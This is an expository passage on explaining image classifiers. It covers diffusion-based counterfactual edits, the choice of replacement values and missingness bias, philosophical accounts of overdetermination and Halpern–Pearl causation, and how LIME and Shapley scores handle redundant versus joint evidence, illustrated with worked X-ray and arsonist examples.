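Step 4 is fast but can be inaccurate. For a pixel of 0.5 with noise of 1.0 and ᾱ = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the formula gives (1.0 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575, an error of 0.075. At ᾱ = 0.1, the same error in the noise estimate would shift the pixel by 0.3.

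Guo and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on photographs of faces. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of the generated and real pictures. A lower FID indicates greater realism.

| Version | FID | Class changed |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 97.2% |
| Quick estimate, weak push, no marked areas | 95.76 | 55.2% |
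| Push eight times as strong | 15.94 | 100% |
| Strong push inside a fixed area | 4.21 | 99.7% |
| Full method, areas recomputed at every step | 0.71 | 100% |

The quick estimate alone badly degrades the images, but adding the moving areas more than offsets the loss. STEEX, a GAN-based method, scored 10.2 on the same task. The full method is over 30 times as fast as DiME.

Any method that leaves most of the photograph alone gets a better FID, because the untouched part is real, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. When they compared the edited faces with a separate set of real ones, the lead over DiME shrank to 3.29 against 4.89. The 100% isn't much evidence of a good explanation either, since the method changes the picture until the classifier assigns it to the new class. No one has a list of correct counterfactuals to check the results against.

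Counterfactuals are harder to produce for everyday photographs than for faces. Between "sorrel" (a reddish horse) and "zebra", MaskDiME changed the class 99.7% of the time, with an FID of 32.5. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) reports a lower rate of 94.7% but a much better FID of 8.0. Its method changes only a region fixed in advance, which the user can draw by hand, so the user can test whether changing one particular thing would be enough to change the class.

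Two newer methods come from largely the same group at the Technical University of Denmark. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level, refines the picture at most 15 times, and stops once the new class reaches a probability of 0.85. On a set of sharper face photographs, stopping early improved the FID from 3.47 to 1.98. The class changed 99.9% of the time either way, so the additional editing was unnecessary. FiRe is about three times as fast as MaskDiME, and it also removed pacemakers from chest X-rays.

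*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to CLEAR Image, edits a compressed version of the picture. The classifier's push can work against the generator's, so CLEAR weakens the part of the classifier's push that conflicts. For example, if the generator moves the picture in the direction (1, 0) and the classifier pushes it in the direction (−0.3, 1), CLEAR shrinks the −0.3 to −0.13 and leaves the 1 unchanged. The more directly the two conflict, the more it removes. On the sharper faces, its FID was 2.18, against 2.51 for MaskDiME, and it was 2.5 times as fast.

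*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user switch recognisable concepts on and off inside the generator. This avoids the separate classifier for noisy images that some diffusion methods need.

### What to put where a segment was

A method that only scores segments needs a replacement value that removes the segment's evidence without adding new evidence, but the resulting picture doesn't have to be convincing. Much can depend on the choice of value, as some invented figures show. The X-ray this time has a single patch of fluid, and the classifier gives "pleural effusion" a probability of 0.98.

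| Replacement value | Probability with the fluid replaced | Probability with part of the shoulder replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Blur | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Matching part of a healthy X-ray | 0.06 | 0.97 |

Replacing the shoulder with black lowers the probability by 0.43, and replacing the fluid with black lowers it by 0.63, so the shoulder seems about two-thirds as important as the fluid. With blur, neither region seems to matter much. Using a healthy X-ray as the replacement gives the sensible answer here, but it also has problems.

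#### Black and other plain colours

A classifier trained on ordinary pictures has probably never seen one with black squares cut out of it, so its output may be a reaction to the squares. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small patches of everyday photographs and had ResNet50 classify them. It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. When half of every photograph was blacked out, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

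Jain and colleagues then tested how the fill colour affects explanations from LIME, which scores segments by switching them on and off at random and has to fill the switched-off segments with something. They ran LIME with eight colours and compared the top-ranked segments for each of the 28 pairs of colours. They divided the number of segments that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists of ten with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. For ResNet50, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. Two people explaining the same decision, one using red and the other blue, could therefore point to almost unrelated parts of the picture.

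Another test measured how quickly the class changed as the top-ranked segments were blacked out. LIME's ranking did no better on ResNet50 than a random one, because blacking out almost anything changed the class. This may be as much a failure of the test as of LIME, since both use the same kind of replacement.

Vision transformers avoid the need for a replacement colour, because some of their patches can be omitted with nothing put in their place. LIME's lists then agree perfectly, but only because there is no colour to choose. The removal test gives better evidence for omitting patches. On a transformer, removing patches in the order LIME ranked them changed the class faster than following a random ranking or one made for ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers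 classify correctly when they discard the masked patches.

Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out. This largely removed the bias, but an explanation of the retrained network's decisions may not hold for the original network.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same problem in a transformer that detects brain tumours, when they used black patches instead of leaving patches out. In one scan, covering only irrelevant areas changed the output from "tumor" to "healthy" with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift:

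Σ q × log(q / p),

where p is a class's frequency on whole pictures, q is its frequency on masked ones, and the sum runs over all classes. If a classifier divides whole scans evenly between two classes but calls 90% of the masked ones healthy, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its raw scores z to Wz + b, with W and b chosen so that the corrected output for a masked picture matches the class of the whole picture. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers, and the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. However, when the black patches cover the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but the measure still counts it towards the bias and the correction is still fitted to produce "tumor". The correction could therefore remove some genuine responses to missing evidence.

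#### Blur, inpainting and contrast images

Blur keeps the picture's colours and rough shapes, so the result is closer to the classifier's training images, but it may leave the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs heavily and could still roughly tell what many of them showed. ResNet50 had less missingness bias with blur than with plain colours, but blur did not eliminate it.

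Inpainting fills a removed image region with what a generative model predicts from the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used it in three existing methods instead of filling regions with blur, noise or grey. All three methods became more accurate on the paper's measures and less sensitive to their settings. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* uses many plausible fillings instead of one.

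The better an inpainting model is at inferring a missing region from its surroundings, the more likely it is to put back what the test was meant to remove. If someone cuts out a dog's snout, the model may use the rest of the dog to paint in a new snout. The classifier then assigns the same class, and the snout seems unimportant.

A contrast image avoids this by supplying content from the foil class, such as healthy lung in place of fluid. CLEAR Image takes its replacement values from such an image, and White and colleagues compared these values with black ones. But the segment's score also includes the effects of any other differences the replacement introduces, such as a darker X-ray or a slight change in the patient's angle. The score also depends on the foil class. A segment that matters when healthy lung replaces it may not matter when the replacement comes from an X-ray with pneumonia.

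### Can counterfactuals explain without an equation?

White and Garcez, who both worked on CLEAR Image, object that a list of counterfactuals explains little without an equation. Their objection fits Woodward's demand for an equation, since a single counterfactual gives only one point where the result differs.

Suppose one lender approves anyone whose income reaches £45,000, and another approves anyone whose income plus half their savings reaches £45,000. Someone with an income of £30,000 and no savings gets the same closest counterfactual from both, an income of £45,000. If that person then inherits £30,000, only the second lender will approve the loan, a difference the counterfactual doesn't show.

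For the X-ray with two patches of fluid, an equation can tell us more than the counterfactual that removes both:

probability = 0.04 + 0.93L + 0.93R − 0.92LR,

where L is 1 if the left patch is visible and 0 if it is covered, and R does the same for the right. This gives 0.98 with both visible, 0.97 with either one and 0.04 with neither. The last term shows that a second patch adds almost nothing once the first is there.

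A list of all four cases would contain the same information, but its length doubles with each added segment. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that a shorter list, of all the minimal changes, is enough to work out every smallest sufficient set, so the objection is too strong if it covers such lists. However, these lists record only whether the class changes, not how much the probability changes. Equations also have a weakness, since for a real classifier they are usually approximations that need checking.

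Wachter and colleagues instead want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of these requires knowing the classifier's internal logic. Someone who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get a loan can plan accordingly, as long as their other circumstances and the lender's model stay the same. If they can't earn more, several varied counterfactuals may include one they can act on.

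This seems right for deciding what to do, but less so for understanding a decision. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that counterfactuals describe only some of what a decision depends on. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but race may still have played a part even if it doesn't.

The person who acts on a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is rarely the person in the image, since a patient can't choose to have a different X-ray. An engineer, however, might see that erasing a pacemaker from the X-ray changes the classifier's output from "heart disease" to "healthy", and decide to collect better training data. Bender and colleagues report using counterfactuals to make a classifier rely less on misleading cues, which also improved its accuracy.

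Counterfactual explanations might also help people learn. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart and gave them feedback after each mistake. Students who saw counterfactual regions later classified 78.8% of new photographs correctly, compared with 74.3% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% for those given feedback alone. The advantage over feedback alone reached only 87% confidence, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only 51%, which is hardly any evidence. Nine people with no background in machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without them.

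## Overdetermination: when several regions are each enough

Two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment and shatter it, though either rock would have been enough. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, asks whether each throw caused the shattering or only the two together did. The X-ray with two patches of fluid raises the same question, because either patch is enough for the classifier to output "pleural effusion".

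Under the but-for test, the most familiar test for causation, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Without the first vandal, the second rock would still have shattered the window, so the first throw fails the test. The second throw fails for the same reason. By this test, neither throw is a cause, which seems wrong, since the window didn't shatter by itself. Replacing one segment of an image at a time applies the same test and goes wrong in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), forty years of debate have cast doubt on any simple account of this kind.

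### Joint causes and preemption

Overdetermination occurs when several causes of equal standing are each enough to produce the effect. In an image, this means that two or more separate regions are each sufficient for the same result. Overdetermination is easy to confuse with two other patterns.

Causes are joint when each one is needed for the effect. A match lights only if someone strikes it and there is oxygen, and the but-for test correctly identifies both as causes. Similarly, the two patches are joint causes if the classifier outputs "pleural effusion" only when both are visible.

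In preemption, one cause forestalls another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, so Billy's rock has nothing left to hit. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle, but hardly anyone doubts that Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's wasn't. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a standard model of the case with three equations:

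- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits.

Only the second equation treats the two children differently. If we leave out the hits, the three equations reduce to a single equation, in which the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. That is also the equation for the two vandals, so we can't tell preemption from overdetermination without the intermediate steps.

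Perturbation methods usually treat a classifier as a single step from pixels to label, so preemption can't appear in their results. Inside the network, the signal from the left patch might block the signal from the right one, but covering the patches could still produce the same probabilities as if both had counted equally.

The same failure occurs when researchers switch off internal parts of a network to see which ones matter. If either of two parts is enough to perform a function, switching off one alone changes little, so both may look useless. Preemption can also occur, with one part performing a function only when another is off.

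Two rocks hitting a window at the same instant would be a coincidence, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim concluded that overdetermination must be very unlikely. Schaffer replies that overdetermination is everywhere. When one big rock hits a window, the rock's eastern and western halves may each be enough to break the glass. In J. L. Mackie's example, a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut when part of the hammer head would have been enough.

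An image can be overdetermined because it shows two separate patches of fluid, each enough for the classification. The patches may share a cause, since heart failure often causes fluid around both lungs. A single large patch can also become two sufficient regions if a segment boundary runs through it and each half is enough. Whether an image counts as overdetermined therefore depends partly on how the method divides it.

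### Each rock, or only the pair?

Schaffer argues that each throw was a cause. Someone who knows only about the first throw can predict the shattering and explain it by citing that throw. A judge would not acquit the first vandal just because a second one also threw a rock. A complete physical process runs from each hand to the window. And if neither rock caused anything, it is hard to see how the two together could have.

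Mackie and David Lewis found the intuitions unclear and concluded on theoretical grounds that only the pair was a cause. Schaffer suggests that such intuitions depend on the wording. If a story describes nine riflemen, we think each one caused the death, but if it describes one firing squad, we think the squad did.

D. H. Mellor argued that a cause has to make its effect more probable. The first throw doesn't, because the second already makes the shattering certain. Schaffer replies that even undisputed causes can fail this requirement. If a weak vandal's throw stops a strong vandal from throwing, it may make the window less likely to break and still break it.

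Only some of these arguments apply to image classifiers. The argument from blame doesn't, because a patch of fluid can't be blamed, and the argument from tracing a process doesn't, because a single-step model has no process to trace. The argument from prediction does apply, since the left patch alone gives a probability of 0.96. Mellor's point also applies, since adding the left patch when the right one is already visible raises the probability by only 0.01.

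Another approach, Mackie's INUS condition, treats a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The first throw is insufficient alone because the window must also be unprotected. Together, the throw and the lack of protection are sufficient, and the throw is a necessary part of that combination. The combination is unnecessary because the second throw would also have broken the window.

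Under Richard Wright's very similar NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the test to a 1985 article in which Wright built on Mackie and on a largely identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Each vandal's throw was a cause under the NESS test.

Mackie reached the opposite conclusion because, as Schaffer reports it, he also required a cause to be part of every minimally sufficient condition that actually occurs. The second throw and the unprotected window form such a condition without the first throw, so the first throw does not count as a cause.

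Lawyers have a practical reason to prefer the NESS test, since neither vandal would be liable under the but-for test. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, say that most scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, says that academics generally accept the analysis, as do a growing number of the courts that know of it.

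The NESS test is easy to apply to images. A sufficient region is a minimal set of segments that keeps the result, so removing any segment would make it insufficient. A segment therefore passes the test if it belongs to at least one sufficient region. Both patches on the X-ray pass, although each fails the but-for test.

Philosophers have proposed other answers. Andreas and Guenther (2022) set aside the information that the effect occurred and ask whether the effect will occur if the cause does. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that there is sometimes no definite fact about whether one thing caused another, and that this allows new ways of thinking about overdetermination.

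### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation for models made of equations. A modified version of it is the basis for much of the work on overdetermined images. The notation is compact:

- M is the model and u is the context, meaning the background facts that settle what actually happens.
- (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context.
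- [X ← x′] means that we set X to x′ regardless of its usual equation. X can be one variable or several.
- ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** Both really happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ becomes false when we change X and hold W where it was: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
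- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC2.

With W empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC2 solves preemption by letting us hold other variables fixed. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so we may hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0. If we then take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not Billy throws.

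Suppose an image has two segments, L and R, and a classifier outputs "diseased" if either is visible. Both are visible, so L = 1 and R = 1.

1. Try L alone. If we set L to 0, the output is still "diseased" because of R. Holding R fixed doesn't help, since its actual value is 1. So L alone fails AC2.
2. R alone fails for the same reason.
3. Try the pair. If we set both to 0, the output changes, which satisfies AC2. Neither segment would do alone, which satisfies AC3.

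The actual cause is therefore the pair, and each segment is part of it. If the classifier needed both segments, setting L alone to 0 would change the output. L and R would then each be a cause by themselves, and the pair would fail AC3. The definition thus separates overdetermination from joint causation, but the distinction is less clear in ordinary speech because Halpern's convention is to call any part of a cause a cause.

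Earlier versions of the definition, unlike the modified one, allowed W to take values that it did not actually have, subject to some restrictions. We could then hold R at 0, and L would count as a cause by itself. Choosing between these versions is close to choosing whether to call each rock a cause or only the pair.

In a single-step model, replacing one segment never changes another, so holding other segments fixed makes no difference. The actual causes of a classification are therefore its counterfactual sets, the smallest sets of segments whose replacement changes the class.

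### Sufficient causes and the three arsonists

An actual cause identifies what we would have to take away to prevent the effect, but not what would have been enough to produce it. To identify what is enough, Chockler and Halpern use Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause, which has four conditions. The proposed cause and the effect must both have happened. At least one part of the proposed cause must belong to an actual cause of the effect. Bringing about the proposed cause must produce the effect in every context under consideration, not only the actual one. And no smaller part of the proposed cause may meet the other three conditions.

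Their example is a dry forest with three arsonists, who may find themselves in different situations:

| Situation | Matches needed to burn the forest | Who drops one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Arsonists 1 and 2 |
| 2 | One | All three |
| 3 | Two | Arsonists 1 and 3 |
| 4 | Two | Nobody |

Chockler and Halpern give only the first three situations and conclude that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together are a sufficient cause in situations 1 and 2. But in all three, making arsonist 1 drop a match is enough to burn the forest, so the pair would not be minimal. Adding situation 4, where one match would not be enough, makes their conclusion correct.

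In situation 1, saving the forest would require removing both matches, so the pair is the actual cause. The pair is also a sufficient cause, because making arsonists 1 and 2 both drop their matches burns the forest in all four situations, while making only one of them do so doesn't. In situation 2, the actual cause is all three matches, but the first two are still a sufficient cause because they are part of the actual cause and would be enough without the third. In situation 3, the first two are not a sufficient cause, because arsonist 2 didn't drop a match.

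Chockler and Halpern's definition requires only that part of a sufficient cause belong to an actual cause. They compare it with a stricter definition by Mothilal and colleagues, which requires some part of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself. The difference matters for overdetermined images. Suppose three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote to win. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, any one voter's support explains the victory. Under the stricter definition, only all three votes together do. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose, its tail and hind paws, and its front paws and fur might each be enough for the label "cat". The stricter definition would accept only the combination of all of them, which is strange when any one is enough.

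If a tumour in any of several places is enough for a classifier to output "tumour", then the output "no tumour" depends on all of those places being clear. Chockler and Halpern therefore expect a good explanation of "no tumour" to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler apply these ideas directly to pixels. Each pixel is either visible or masked, and the only effect is whether the class stays the same. They define three kinds of explanation:

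- A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the class when everything else is masked. This is a sufficient region.
- A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose masking changes the class. This is a counterfactual set.
- A complete explanation is a smallest set that does both.

"Smallest" means that no part of the set would do, so one image can have several such sets of different sizes. For the two patches on the X-ray, the definitions give:

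| Explanation | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | {L} and {R} | {L, R} |
| Necessary | {L, R} | {L} and {R} |
| Complete | {L, R} | {L, R} |

Again, only the separate tests tell the two classifiers apart, because the complete explanation is the same for both.

Kelly and Chockler prove that checking any of these explanations exactly is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their program therefore approximates:

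1. Rank the pixels with ReX, by an estimate of how much each contributes to the class.
2. Add the pixels in that order to a blank picture and, at the same time, mask the same pixels in a copy of the original.
3. Stop when the first picture has the original class with a high enough probability and the second has a different class.

The result is one approximately complete explanation and a class for the rest of the picture. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "leaf beetle" once the complete explanation for "ladybug" was removed. When the program masked the muzzle of a colobus monkey, the class became "guenon", another monkey. The network apparently needed the muzzle to identify the kind of monkey, but not to classify the animal as a monkey. In a stranger case, MobileNet, a smaller network, wrongly classified a picture as an ox and labelled the rest of it "moped".

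Kelly and Chockler tested three networks on three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet, whose classes form a hierarchy. The new class was generally not far from the original in this hierarchy. ResNet50 usually needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete explanations.

They also looked for complete explanations, which reproduce the original probability to four decimal places. On average, these took up about 53% of the picture with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. Sufficient regions found with ReX averaged about 4%. In the washbasin photograph, matching the probability took 82% of the picture. The extra pixels lowered the probability, even though the network labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone. Much of a picture can therefore affect the probability without being needed for the classification.

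### Why the two kinds of region must overlap

Kelly and Chockler call a classifier monotonic if adding more of the original picture never undoes a result. For such a classifier, every counterfactual set shares at least one segment with every sufficient region. If it didn't, replacing the counterfactual set would leave a whole sufficient region visible, and the result would stay the same.

The reverse also holds, because if a set shares a segment with every sufficient region, replacing that set leaves none of those regions intact. The counterfactual sets are therefore exactly the smallest sets that share a segment with every sufficient region. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this link for logic-based explanations.

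For example, suppose that an X-ray has a large patch of fluid, a, that is enough by itself, and two small patches, b and c, that are enough only together. The sufficient regions are {a} and {b, c}. To find the counterfactual sets, we can try every replacement:

| Replaced | Still visible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | Diseased |
| b | a, c | Diseased |
| c | a, b | Diseased |
| a, b | c | Healthy |
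| a, c | b | Healthy |
| b, c | a | Diseased |
| a, b, c | Nothing | Healthy |

Replacing any one segment doesn't change the result. We have to replace the large patch, a, and at least one of the small pair, b and c, so the counterfactual sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. Replacing all three also works, but it isn't minimal. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a segment with both {a, b} and {a, c} are {a} and {b, c}, which are the sufficient regions we started with.

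The two complete explanations in this example are the same as the counterfactual sets. Each contains a, which is sufficient alone, and replacing all of either explanation changes the result. Complete explanations of a monotonic classifier always overlap, because each contains a sufficient region and a counterfactual set, and the sufficient region in one must overlap the counterfactual set in the other. Overdetermination therefore can't be found by looking for non-overlapping complete explanations.

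The theorem also explains why testing one segment at a time can't work when an image is overdetermined. Separate sufficient regions share no segments, so replacing any one segment leaves at least one region intact and doesn't change the result.

If every segment fails the necessity test, that suggests redundancy but doesn't prove overdetermination. For example, if two matches are needed to burn the forest and three arsonists each drop one, no single match makes a difference. But the smallest sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Any two of them overlap, so the fire lacks the separate sufficient sets that overdetermination requires.

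### When more of the picture undoes the result

Real classifiers are not monotonic, as the ladybug photograph showed. A small set of pixels, a, is enough for the class "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels, b, changes the class to "eft", and adding the rest of the photograph, c, changes it back.

Replacing c in the full photograph leaves a and b, so the class changes to "eft". Some part of c is therefore a counterfactual set, and it does not overlap a, which is sufficient. Kelly and Chockler point out that this makes the photograph a counterexample to the theorem. The proof fails because the class can change even when all of a stays visible.

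As a result, we can no longer work out the sufficient regions from the counterfactual sets. Suppose a, b and c are three segments, a and c together also give "ladybug", and nothing does without a. The counterfactual sets are then {a} and {c}. From these we would conclude that the only sufficient region is {a, c}, when a alone is enough. Finding a segment that passes the necessity test also no longer rules out overdetermination, because there may be separate sufficient regions that don't contain it.

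One remedy is Kelly and Chockler's multi-context definition of a sufficient region, which must keep the class across a whole set of contexts, such as every possible masking of the other pixels. In the three-segment example, {a} fails because adding b changes the class, while {a, c} passes. The theorem then holds for every classifier, because leaving such a region visible guarantees the result. The disadvantage is the amount of testing, since checking one candidate region of three segments in an image with 20 would take 2¹⁷ = 131,072 perturbed images.

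One photograph is enough to show that the assumption can fail, but not to show how often it does. It seems reasonable to use the theorem to help choose which regions to examine, and then test each one on the classifier.

### Are pixels independent?

The single-step model assumes that changing one pixel doesn't change any other, which looks doubtful because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. Chockler and Halpern think there may well be causal connections between pixels, and they leave this problem to future research. They imagine two pixels, where switching on the first turns the second off. A classifier labels the image "active" if either is on. This has the same structure as Suzy and Billy's rocks, and a method that ignores the coupling can't represent it.

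Chockler and colleagues later defended the assumption. They argue that a classifier works on data, not on the objects that the data represent. Pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated because of how the world produced them, but masking one does not change the others. Similarly, when a real person steps in front of a bus, the parts of the bus that are still visible look the same as before. They make an exception for concept bottleneck models, which first identify concepts in an image and then use them to choose a class, and for other models meant to learn causes as well as correlations.

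This is a good reply if the question is how the classifier responds to a given array of pixels, but it doesn't establish what would have happened if the patient had been healthy. A large amount of fluid on one side of the chest can push the heart towards the other. Covering the fluid in the image leaves the heart displaced, whereas an X-ray of the same patient without the fluid would show it in a different place. Answering the question about the healthy patient requires a model of the body as well as of the classifier.

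### How narrowly to define the result

Martin Bunzl argued that overdetermination is impossible. If two rocks shatter a window and the effect is defined as that exact shattering, then both rocks were needed, because either one alone would have broken the glass slightly differently. On this view, supposed cases of overdetermination are cases of joint causation described in too little detail.

Schaffer objects that such a narrow definition counts too many things as causes. A dog barking in the distance during a murder makes a tiny physical difference to the murder, but it isn't a cause of the death. *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) also rejects the view that every case of overdetermination is really joint causation.

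For a classifier, we can choose the effect and see what follows. A label is exactly the same label however many patches support it, so Bunzl's argument has no grip on it. Probabilities are different. The X-ray's is 0.98 with both patches visible (with or without the rest of the picture), 0.97 with one patch covered and 0.96 with one patch alone. Treating the rest of the picture as a third segment, N, we get:

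| Result to explain | Sufficient regions | Counterfactual sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | {L}, {R} | {L, R} |
| At least 0.965 | {L, R}, {L, N}, {R, N} | {L, R}, {L, N}, {R, N} |
| At least 0.975 | {L, R} | {L}, {R} |

The classifier and the picture are the same in all three rows. At 0.5 the result is overdetermined. At 0.975 the same patches are joint causes, and each passes the but-for test. At 0.965, as with the three arsonists when two matches are needed, no segment is necessary, but any two sufficient regions overlap.

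A broad definition of the effect can treat very unequal causes as equals. With a threshold of 0.5, a patch that gives a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one that gives 0.98. White and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul (2009) for the usual view that the effect should be defined narrowly enough that all the sufficient causes have nearly the same impact. They therefore set their default threshold at 0.99, and at that level the invented X-ray would not count as overdetermined.

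## Importance scores for segments

Sufficient regions and counterfactual sets are sets of segments, but a saliency map gives each segment its own importance score. Methods calculate these scores by different rules. Two very simple classifiers show how much the resulting scores differ.

Each classifier looks at a picture with two segments, left and right. EITHER needs at least one of them to be visible, and BOTH needs the two together:

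| Visible | EITHER | BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Left only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Right only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Left and right | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two segments overdetermine the result in EITHER and jointly cause it in BOTH. They play the same role within each classifier, so any sensible rule gives them equal scores.

### Removing one segment or adding one

The simplest score is how far the probability falls when one segment, i, is replaced. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many explanation methods in a common notation, writes this score as u(D) − u(D without i), where D is the set of all segments and u(S) is the output when only the segments in S are visible. For EITHER the score is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, and for BOTH it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

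The opposite rule starts with every segment replaced and puts one back. That gives 0.98 for EITHER and 0 for BOTH.

These two rules are the necessity and sufficiency tests in numerical form, and each needs only one perturbed image per segment. But they use only images with one segment removed or with only one segment kept. If any two of three segments are enough to produce the result, as with the three arsonists when two matches are needed, both rules give every segment a score of zero. Other rules therefore use images in which different combinations of segments are removed.

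### LIME's linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour near one input. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the standard version for images:

1. Divide the picture into segments with Quickshift, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour.
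2. Make 1,000 perturbed images. In each one, keep or replace every segment with equal probability. The default replacement value is the segment's own average colour.
3. Run the classifier on all of them.
4. Give each perturbed image a weight, which is smaller the more segments have changed.
5. Find the equation b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … that best predicts the probabilities, where each z is 1 if that segment is visible and 0 if it isn't. "Best" means the smallest weighted total of squared errors, plus a small penalty for large coefficients.
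6. Highlight the segments with the largest positive coefficients, usually five of them.

The coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on are the importance scores. If all four pictures in the table count equally and there is no penalty, the equations are:

EITHER: probability = 0.255 + 0.49L + 0.49R

BOTH: probability = −0.235 + 0.49L + 0.49R

The scores are identical because each one is the average effect of making a segment visible, and in both classifiers that effect is 0.98 half the time and 0 the other half. The average doesn't show that the effect is 0.98 in EITHER when the other segment is hidden, but in BOTH when the other segment is visible.

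LIME gives more weight to pictures with more segments visible, rather than weighting all pictures equally. The default weight is exp(−(1 − √v)² / 0.125), where v is the fraction of segments still visible. This gives 1 for the original picture, 0.50 when half the segments are visible and only 0.0003 when none are. With two segments, the empty picture would therefore have almost no effect on the fit, and the scores would be about 0.001 for EITHER and 0.98 for BOTH, almost the same as the removal scores.

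However, the photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui used had about 60 segments on average. With that many, nearly every perturbed image has about half its segments visible, whether or not the two important ones are among them. The weights therefore vary little, and the scores are about 0.48 for EITHER and 0.50 for BOTH. In ordinary use, LIME thus gives almost the same scores for the two classifiers.

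Garreau and Mardaoui also prove a more general result about a detector that responds only when all of a fixed shape is visible. If the shape covers p segments, each gets a score of roughly 1/2^(p−1) when the weights are nearly equal. They find it reasonable that the segments share the importance evenly. But the total shrinks as p grows. Five segments get 1/16 each, or 0.31 altogether, even though the output depends on nothing else. They would also get 1/16 each if the detector responded whenever at least one of them was visible.

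### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group earns among its members. For a picture, it works like this:

1. Start with every segment replaced.
2. Restore the segments one at a time, and record how much the probability rises each time.
3. Do this for every possible order, and average each segment's contributions.

The left segment adds 0.98 for EITHER if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. These values are swapped for BOTH, so the segment's average contribution is 0.49 in each case.

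*Explaining by Removing* gives the general formula, which avoids listing the orders:

score of i = (1/d) × Σ [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

Here d is the number of segments, S runs over all sets that leave out i, |S| is the number of segments in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size.

The tie is unavoidable because Shapley scores must add up to the difference between the full picture and the empty one, and segments that always contribute equally must get equal scores. That difference is 0.98 for both EITHER and BOTH, so each of the two equal segments gets 0.49. Any other rule with these two properties would also give the same scores for both classifiers. According to *Explaining by Removing*, Shapley values account for redundancy and complementary behaviour. They give redundant segments some credit, but they don't show whether the segments were redundant or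 complementary.

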